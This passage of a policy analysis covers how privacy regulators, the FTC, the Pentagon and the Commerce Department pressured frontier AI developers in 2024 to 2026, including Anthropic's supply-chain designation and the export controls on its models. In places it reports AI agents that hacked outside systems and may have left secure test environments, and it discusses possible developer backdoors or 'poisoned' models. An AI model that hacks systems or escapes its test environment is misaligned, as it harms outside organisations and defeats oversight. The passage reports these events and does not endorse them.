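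In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission made an urgent application to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. No lead authority had used such powers against AI training before. The case ended in September, when X agreed to stop the processing permanently. The commission still opened a formal inquiry in April 2025 into the use of European posts to train Grok.

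A year's delay is much longer than the 13 days OpenAI waited to release GPT-5.6 to the public. However, the Irish interventions delayed the use of only one collection of data, and Meta and xAI could keep building models and training them on American posts and other sources. The main drawback was probably that their models learned less from European languages and local events, a problem for Europeans who wanted a good chatbot as well as privacy.

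### When a model itself contains personal data

The opinion that Ireland requested, adopted on December 17, 2024, considers whether a developer that deletes its training data after training still holds personal data in the model's weights. Nobody can look up a name in the weights as they could in a database. If the weights contained no personal data, the GDPR would not cover them, though it would still cover users' conversations.

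In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner concluded that large language models do not store personal data. The EDPB took a stricter position. It said that information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights and may be recoverable, even though it looks nothing like the original text, so a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Some models are never anonymous, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

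For other models, the EDPB requires two probabilities to be insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone could extract personal data directly from the model, and that ordinary questions would produce such data, even by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the time and money an attack would take.

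Suppose a model has memorised a woman's phone number from an old bicycle advert. If the developer adds a filter that stops the chatbot from giving out phone numbers, the number becomes harder to get by asking. But it is still in the weights, and someone with a copy of them could try to recover it without the filter. A model that only a company's employees can use is therefore easier to defend as anonymous than an open-weight one.

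Developers have a strong reason to prove that a model is anonymous. The EDPB considers that if a developer used personal data unlawfully but then made the model anonymous, the earlier violation should not make it unlawful to operate the model. If the model still contains personal data, the violation may affect the model's later use. A business that adopts another company's model should check how the developer got the data, and can't ignore a court's or regulator's finding that the developer got it unlawfully. One ruling against a developer could therefore worry all its business customers.

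A data protection authority may fine the company, suspend the processing or order the company to erase the part of the dataset that was processed unlawfully. If that is not possible, the authority may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate. The EDPB mentions retraining as a possible remedy and tells authorities to consider cost, technical feasibility and the seriousness of the violation. Deleting a frontier model with hundreds of millions of users would be hard to justify as proportionate.

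The opinion guides national authorities and leaves most decisions to them. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Lölfing counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might", and expected the authorities to reach different conclusions. Some vagueness was unavoidable, because methods of extracting data from models keep improving. But the opinion gives little help to a developer that wants to know before training whether its finished model will count as personal data.

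### European reform in 2026

The European Commission tried to provide more certainty in November 2025 by proposing the digital omnibus, a package of changes to several EU laws. According to *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, a European Parliament paper, a new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI, subject to conditions, and the package would also narrow the definition of personal data. If a company replaced the names in its records with codes and gave the records to a developer that had no means of identifying anyone, the records would not be personal data for the developer.

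Member states opposed Article 88c in a compromise text of April 15, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They were stricter than the EU's data protection bodies, which had supported the article in February on the condition that it included safeguards, as Agence Europe also reported.

The headline exaggerates the effect. Without Article 88c, the law would stay as it is. Developers would not get an explicit assurance, but they could still rely on the general legitimate-interest rule, which the EDPB already accepts for AI training if a developer passes the test. In May, Euronews' *Imperfect AI omnibus arrives all eyes turn to digital omnibus* (2026) said the status quo was winning but predicted months of further debate on the article and the definition of personal data. Until an amendment takes effect, developers have to justify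 their training data under the existing GDPR and the EDPB's 2024 opinion.

National authorities have meanwhile turned to how people use finished models. The Garante formally warned users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff about deepfakes (Garante Privacy, 2026). This puts much less pressure on developers than the 2023 order did.

### The Federal Trade Commission's powers

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the FTC relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

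This law gives the FTC a good case against a developer that promises never to train on private chats and then does so. It is much less useful against scraping, because a developer has usually promised nothing to the people whose web pages it copies. The FTC would then have to show that the copying caused them substantial harm. A European authority can ask for the developer's legal basis without proving deception or harm.

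An FTC case usually begins with a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents or testimony. If the staff find a violation, the company often settles by accepting a consent order, which typically lasts 20 years and may require regular outside audits. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek large penalties for breaking a consent order. A first case against a developer could therefore matter mostly because the order would set rules for the developer's later models.

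### Model deletion orders

A model deletion order, also called algorithmic disgorgement, requires a company to delete models trained on unlawfully obtained data as well as the data itself. Deleting only the data would let the company keep most of what it had gained from the violation.

In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, accepted an FTC order to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, but it paid no fine. According to the FTC, the company told people that it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, although it was on by default for most users. Everalbum also used some of their photos to develop face-recognition technology that it sold to other businesses.

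WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case in 2022 over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The government alleged that they had collected children's data without proper parental consent, violating the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The companies agreed to destroy any algorithms derived from the data. They also paid $1.5 million, because that statute, unlike Section 5, allows fines for a first violation.

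In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled an FTC case over its use of face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that false matches led staff to follow, search and accuse innocent customers. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had developed from them. The case had more to do with the harm the system did than with how Rite Aid obtained its data, so the FTC can seek deletion over such harm as well as over broken promises about data.

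These orders are a weak guide to what would happen to a frontier developer. All the companies used fairly narrow systems, and none depended on its model as heavily as OpenAI depends on GPT. The companies also settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could force deletion.

A frontier model is trained on data from millions of sources, and developers have no reliable way to remove the influence of one of them. If the FTC proved that a small part of the data was unlawful, ordering the model deleted would destroy a very expensive product built mostly from other data. A court might well prefer a narrower remedy, such as requiring the developer to train future models without the unlawful data. The threat of deletion is more credible for a version tuned on a separate set of customer conversations, because the developer could delete that version and keep the underlying model.

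### What the FTC's inquiries cover

The FTC's 2023 investigation of OpenAI was partly about privacy. *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*, a summary by the law firm FKKS, says the agency was looking into whether the company had put "personal reputations and data at risk". But the agency's demand for documents focused heavily on marketing, including what OpenAI told the public about its products' accuracy and limitations.

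In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, xAI, Snap and Character Technologies to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. Swift and Miller (2025), in *Google, Meta, OpenAI, others hit by US FTC investigative demand over chatbots*, report that the orders covered data sharing, compliance with children's privacy law, age restrictions and how the companies make money. The FTC also asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC issues orders to companies providing AI chatbots*. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which lets it require answers without accusing the companies of anything.

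The 2026 investigation is mainly about safety. The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers, as Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported. This followed the developers' disclosures about agents that had hacked outside systems. On October 14 the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) includes a spokesperson's confirmation and reports that the investigation began in the summer.

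Curi (2026) gives the most detailed account in *Scoop*, citing a person familiar with the investigation. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards. The FTC also wants marketing materials and documents on privacy policies, and plans to make senior executives testify. Privacy is therefore one subject of the investigation, but nothing reported so far suggests that the FTC is examining the companies' training data or considering a deletion order.

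As with the promises in the White House accord, the FTC could act most easily on false statements, such as a claim that agents stayed inside secure test environments when staff knew otherwise. The agency would find it harder to treat the hacking itself as unfair, because it would have to show substantial harm to consumers, and many of the victims were other organisations.

The investigation also adds to the White House's influence. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force and, according to Yang (2026), reporting for a Chinese financial news site, leads its committee on enforcement and liability. The task force announced in October that all AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. A company that refused would know that Ferguson's agency was already seeking its internal documents.

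This closeness could lead developers to cooperate but also to doubt that the FTC would treat them impartially. In April the FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) opened by presenting the agency's work as a contribution to the "Trump-Vance Administration's achievements", which suggests that the FTC was not trying to convince developers of its independence.

### Who does the testing

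Under privacy law, the developer usually does the testing and the regulator reviews the paperwork. When a developer claims that its model is anonymous, the EDPB wants the regulator to look at who tested it, when, how thoroughly and with what results. The tests include attempts to make the model repeat its training data, to reconstruct that data from the model, and to work out whether a particular person's record was in the data.

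The EDPB warns that passing a test against known attacks shows only that a model resists those attacks. If the developer's documents don't show that it took effective measures, the authority can find a violation without extracting anyone's data. The developer therefore has to prove that its measures were effective, as it would under drug regulation, though usually after the model is in use.

Relying on the developer's tests saves the regulator from recruiting a large team of specialists like UK AISI's, but it also lets the developer choose what to test. Authorities can run their own tests, as the Garante did on ChatGPT in 2023, but asking a public chatbot a few questions is no substitute for access to the internal documents and safeguard-free models that developers gave UK AISI.

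Privacy regulators also have no say in which companies get a model early. They mostly affect which countries get it and when. Bard, for example, reached EU users later than users in the US and UK. In July 2024 Meta went further, saying it would withhold its next models for images and text from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Regulators that seek better treatment of their citizens' data therefore risk delaying those citizens' access to the product.

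These powers do little to address the risks of AI-enabled hacking or weapons. A developer could train a model on lawfully obtained data, publish clear privacy notices and still release a system that can hack a bank. An impact assessment might list stolen bank records as a risk to people's rights, but a privacy regulator would have trouble judging how likely the model was to enable such a theft. The AI Act deals with these dangers more directly.

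Privacy law, like the "eyes off" terms in GSA's drafts, can hinder safety work, because users have rights over the suspicious conversations that developers review. The GDPR can permit such reviews. The EDPB gives better threat detection as an example of a legitimate interest, but a developer must still show that it keeps no more data than it needs.

The American review has the opposite weakness. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* points out that the June 2026 order contains no binding privacy requirements and does not make developers document how they use training data. Federal contracts restrict what developers can do with the government's data but do not protect the public. A model could therefore pass the National Security Agency's classified hacking benchmark and still reveal the bicycle seller's phone number to anyone who asked.

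## Blacklisting and export controls as penalties

A developer that declines a voluntary request from the US government has to consider what officials could do in return under other laws. In 2026 the Trump administration used two kinds of security law against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused contract terms on military use. In June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Congress wrote the supply-chain law to keep sabotaged equipment out of government computers and the export-control law to keep sensitive technology from hostile countries, but both gave officials a quick way to hurt an American AI company.

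### The contract dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a good working relationship between the agencies and the company until late 2025. Anthropic had a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its rules for military customers were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or technically block a forbidden use, so the two bans were purely contractual.

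In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans from them. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

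The Pentagon held that the military decides how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had proposed a procedure for exceptions in which the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time. If they did propose this, a commander would understandably object.

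Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to the military and indispensable to it, a contradiction that Lin later counted against the government. On February 26 Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

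### The federal ban and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company. He added that no business that worked with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have made Amazon and Google, which own stakes in Anthropic and sell to the military, choose between Anthropic and their military business.

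Civilian agencies obeyed within days. The General Services Administration took Claude off USAi, the Treasury stopped using it, and the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

The formal paperwork followed on March 4, when Anthropic received two letters, each relying on a different statute, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Section 3252 of Title 10, which dates from 2010, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Section 4713 of Title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its broader definition covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

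Which court hears a challenge also depends on the statute. A company can contest a section 3252 designation in an ordinary federal trial court. Under the 2018 act, it petitions the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

Neither statute supports a government-wide ban or a boycott by contractors. Just Security described section 3252 as a narrow purchasing power over a small set of highly sensitive systems and "not a sanctions authority". The government later conceded in court that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors.

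### Each side's argument

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2, one business day after the announcements. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He called Claude a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also wrote that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press, and that its leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active operations.

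Anthropic replied that it couldn't do most of this. Once the Pentagon installs a model, the company cannot see its prompts, change it or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version as a separate model before approving it. Amodei had also assured the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the operation in question.

The government produced no evidence against this account and changed its argument, saying that Anthropic might "poison" a future model before delivering it. This is a more serious worry, because testers cannot be sure of finding behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other models of its kind. Its only remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

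### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

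Lin's final ruling on August 27 rested on three main grounds, starting with free speech. The government may not punish a company for protected speech, and Anthropic had argued in public about a matter of great public concern. The government said it had reacted to a refused contract term and would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. Lin didn't believe this, because officials raised a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public, having never mentioned it in months of private negotiation. Hegseth's post then attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Government lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might tamper with its models whatever the contract said, so signing the contract would not have removed the supposed risk.

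The next ground was due process. A company has a right to be heard when the government both damages its reputation and takes away something it was legally entitled to, in this case the chance to compete for federal work. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Unless the matter was urgent, which officials had not shown, they should have told Anthropic their reasons and let it respond before they acted. If they had asked, Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to installed models.

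Lin also found that the Pentagon had violated section 3252 itself. She read its definition as aimed at covert sabotage, which does not include a company openly insisting on a contract term. The secretary must determine that milder measures would not work and explain this to Congress, but his letters contained only a stock sentence. The rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon used one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

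Evidence also suggested that the security rationale was a pretext. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Claude Mythos Preview.

Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. The Pentagon also remained free to choose another supplier.

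### The ruling in Washington

In the case under the 2018 act, however, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, so they scheduled an early hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

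At the hearing on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Two weeks later, the Pentagon reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation. Anthropic complained that it should have been told sooner (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

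In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority thought it was the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology. It also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the designation came from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms and not from its speech (Reason, *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

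The two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, but part of the difference comes from the statutes they applied. The statute Lin applied requires an "adversary", a word that fits a foreign spy much better than an uncooperative contractor. The one Katsas applied covers any person who might manipulate a product, and Anthropic does decide how Claude will behave when it trains the model.

Lin's account of the facts is more convincing, because a company planning sabotage would have good reason to sign the contract and say nothing. But courts usually defer to the military about its own equipment, and the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a much narrower measure than a government-wide ban.

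For now, both rulings stand. Civilian agencies may buy Claude, and military contractors may use it for business unrelated to their Pentagon work. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for the department.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The 2018 act lets an agency postpone the notice in an urgent case, so the dispute over notice may depend on how urgent this case was. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described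 the threats it meant. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in November.

### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department normally controls a product by adding it to a public list, which binds every exporter. It can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which requires that company to get a licence for particular exports as soon as the letter arrives. A competitor with a similar product can keep exporting until it gets its own letter. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the department sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about sales to China.

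Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office could therefore need a licence to work on a controlled model.

When a customer in Toronto uses Claude, text travels to Anthropic's servers and back, but the model's weights stay where they are. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, the Commerce Department had generally treated the use of software on a provider's computers as a service, not an export of the software. In June 2026 it required a licence for access as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this unprecedented.

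### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public on June 9. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for vetted organisations. HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic had given the government a preview before the release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. Within days, there were reports that users could bypass Fable's safeguards.

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei an "is informed" letter. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. It threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

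Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect information on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so it could obey such an order without a complete shutdown. A control meant to protect national security may therefore lead developers to collect more personal data from ordinary users.

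In its response, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Its staff negotiated instead of taking the directive to court.

Two weeks later, in a letter of June 26, Lutnick partly lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5, exempting organisations named in an annex and the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed in return to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which suggests that officials cared mainly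 about who was using the models.

On June 30, Lutnick removed the controls on both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that 18 days passed between the first letter and the last.

### The security case and the legal doubts

*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the government feared military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. A hostile agency can open an account through a front company in a friendly country, which is a reason to restrict more than Chinese and Russian customers. If a public model can break into computers, the government also has reason to act quickly, because delay gives attackers more time. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, concedes that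 the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

Nationality is a crude test for this danger, though. The directive would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while cutting off a British hospital. Lutnick's letter gave no evidence of misuse, and Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Officials had seen the model before its release, so they could have raised their objections then.

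The legal basis is open to doubt as well. *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (Cyber Security News) identified two provisions that the directive relied on. The first, section 4817 of Title 50, permits interim controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies, but the statute has agencies identify those technologies together. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He could be right if the second provision was enough by itself. It is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in a short list of countries, and it lets the bureau notify a company by letter. A court would have to decide whether it covers every foreign national in the world.

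*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a June 18 letter to Lutnick from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, said that the department's action appeared to be a significant new use of export controls, which raised important questions for the wider American AI industry.

Legion, a customer that makes legal technology and has offices and staff in Canada, sued the government in late June, alleging that its Canadian teams' loss of access had seriously harmed its business. A customer risks less by suing than a developer does, because a developer will need officials' goodwill for its next model. The department lifted the controls within about a week, so the government could argue that Legion had its tools back and there was nothing left to decide.

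The Export Control Reform Act also makes it harder to sue over an "is informed" letter, because it exempts decisions made under the act from the law that normally lets companies challenge a federal agency. A challenger has to show that the government violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside the statute, which is much harder than showing that a decision was unreasonable.

### Comparing the two penalties

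| | Supply-chain risk designation | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Three days' warning, then up to 180 days to remove Claude from Pentagon systems | A reported 90 minutes |
| Direct cost to Anthropic | Pentagon contracts and subcontracts | All sales of Fable 5 for 18 days, and of Mythos 5 for 14 days before approved organisations regained access |
| Harm to others | Contractors that had built Claude into their products | Every user of the two models, American or foreign |
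| Access to a court | Both statutes allow a challenge, and Anthropic sued within a week | Very limited grounds, and Anthropic did not sue |

The designation could have cost Anthropic much more than its Pentagon contracts. The company told Lin that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. More than 100 corporate customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then.

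The measures also hurt contractors that had done nothing to offend the Pentagon. Several trade associations told the court that the measures had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that members did not know what to do with products already made with Claude.

Nobody has published a figure for what the export controls cost. Anthropic could keep selling its older models, and the shutdown lasted only 18 days, but on June 12 nobody knew how long it would last. A company with an unreliable product can lose customers permanently, and HSF Kramer warned businesses outside the United States that American AI tools might suddenly become unavailable.

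The designation was therefore the larger financial threat, at least in theory, but the export controls probably put more pressure on the company. Anthropic could fight the designation for months while selling Claude to nearly everyone else, and it had an injunction for most of that time, but it could not have waited six months for a ruling on the export directive with its best models switched off. HSF Kramer took this as a reason for companies in the same position to consider whether negotiating would work faster than suing.

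### Whether other developers changed their behaviour

Blacklisting Anthropic did not get the Pentagon the contract it wanted. The company kept its two bans through a presidential order, two designations and a defeat in the D.C. Circuit. The export controls worked better for the government. Within two weeks, Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on how it released the models, but it was already cooperating on testing before June and might have agreed to some of this anyway.

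The evidence about other developers is less direct. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress believes that OpenAI had taken note of how Anthropic was treated. But Hegseth told Amodei on February 24, before he had punished anyone, that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, so OpenAI may simply have been willing to accept the terms.

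The staged release of GPT-5.6 is a better example, because it came two weeks after the export directive and OpenAI openly disliked the arrangement. The Center for American Progress treats the directive as an implicit threat to all later frontier models. The timing only partly supports this, because OpenAI's talks with officials began before the directive. But the threat may well explain why OpenAI gave way when officials wanted to review its customers one by one.

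Companies that buy from developers reacted more visibly. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although the dispute was unrelated to drugs. After the September ruling, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision had widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors less certain of their position.

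Despite the penalties, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, and four technology trade associations filed another. MeriTalk reported that in April the D.C. Circuit found Anthropic had not shown that the case had chilled its own speech. Lin was more worried about people who had not yet spoken. A group of 38 employees of AI companies had told her that the government's actions discouraged professional debate about the risks of frontier models.

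The law firm HSF Kramer now tells clients that the June 2026 review may be voluntary on its face, but that the threat of last-minute export controls makes it risky not to take part. It gave this advice even though Anthropic had shown the government its model in advance and still received the directive.

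## Whether indirect control amounts to licensing

A developer that joins a voluntary review because its lawyers think staying out is too risky behaves much like a company applying for a licence. Critics on the left and the right say the United States now effectively has a licensing system, which the White House denies. Looking at each part of a licensing system separately helps show what each side has right.

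### Six tests of a licensing system

Drug approval has all six parts:

- **Duty to apply:** The company must ask before it acts. Selling a new drug without approval is illegal.
- **Standard:** The applicant knows what it has to prove, which for a drug is safety and effectiveness.
- **Power to stop release:** The authority can refuse, and a company that goes ahead anyway breaks the law.
- **Deadline:** The authority has a date by which it should answer.
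- **Stated reasons:** A refusal explains what was wrong with the application.
- **Appeal:** The company can ask someone else, eventually a court, to overturn the decision.

A system is licensing if developers must apply for permission and the government can stop a release. The other four features mostly protect the applicant. A government that licensed models without setting deadlines, giving reasons or allowing appeals would be doing it badly, but it would still be licensing them. Counting how many features each policy has would therefore be a mistake.

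| Lever | Duty to apply | Standard | Power to stop release | Deadline | Stated reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | No | No pass mark | No | No | Findings shared, but no decision to explain | No |
| June 2026 review | No | Yes, but classified | No | 30 days for access, none for designation | Only "as appropriate" | No |
| Contract terms | Only to win the contract | Mostly public | No, only over the government's own use | Varies by tender | Usually, for losing bidders | Yes |
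| Privacy enforcement (GDPR) | Only if a high risk remains after safeguards | Public but vague | Yes, by banning the processing of data | Up to 14 weeks for a consultation, none for an investigation | Yes | Yes |
| Export controls | Yes, once the government requires a licence | None published for frontier models | Yes, for foreign users and staff | Generally 90 days for an application | Very few in June 2026 | Very limited |

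Export controls come closest to licensing, because the Commerce Department's letter of June 12 required Anthropic to get a licence. Graylin and Rosenwasser note in Lawfare that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model, only to the chips used to train it. But the letter applied to only one company, came after the model's release and did not legally restrict American users. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, export controls normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, but the department did not tie this order to one.

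Export controls also have a large gap. According to the Institute for Law & AI, they generally do not cover software that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction. A developer that published its weights openly might therefore avoid a control like the one that took Fable offline. A licensing system designed for safety would be unlikely to exempt such models, because nobody can recall them once they are published.

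The June 2026 review is the hardest case. The order doesn't require developers to apply, but Tillipman points out that it also doesn't require the NSA director to wait for a developer's request before designating a model. A standard exists, but few people outside government know what it is. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the unpublished framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models among the things the public did not know.

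Early access is limited to 30 days, but no decision has to be made when that period ends. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* adds that the government and a developer could agree to keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely. Because the developer would have to consent, such an agreement is a greater threat to competitors and the public than to the developer.

Nolan, citing Axios, says a submitted model would be kept in a high-security environment during the review, with limits on access by the company's own employees. This goes further than the order's text. Developers use unreleased models to write code and do research, so these limits could hurt them more than a short launch delay. The limits would also let the government influence how a company uses a model before anyone outside has bought it.

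Privacy enforcement passes more of the tests than the June review does, but it is less like a licence for frontier models because a European regulator judges only how a developer handles personal data. The FTC's role is even less like licensing, since it must win a case or negotiate a settlement before it can make a company delete a model.

Contract terms are easier to distinguish from licensing. An agency can refuse to buy a model or stop using it, but the developer can still sell it to everyone else.

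### The claim that licensing has arrived

The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. The June order supplies the test, officials help choose the first users, and the Commerce Department has shown that it can force a model off the market. A developer that thinks the same government is behind all three might well wait for its approval, even though no law requires it.

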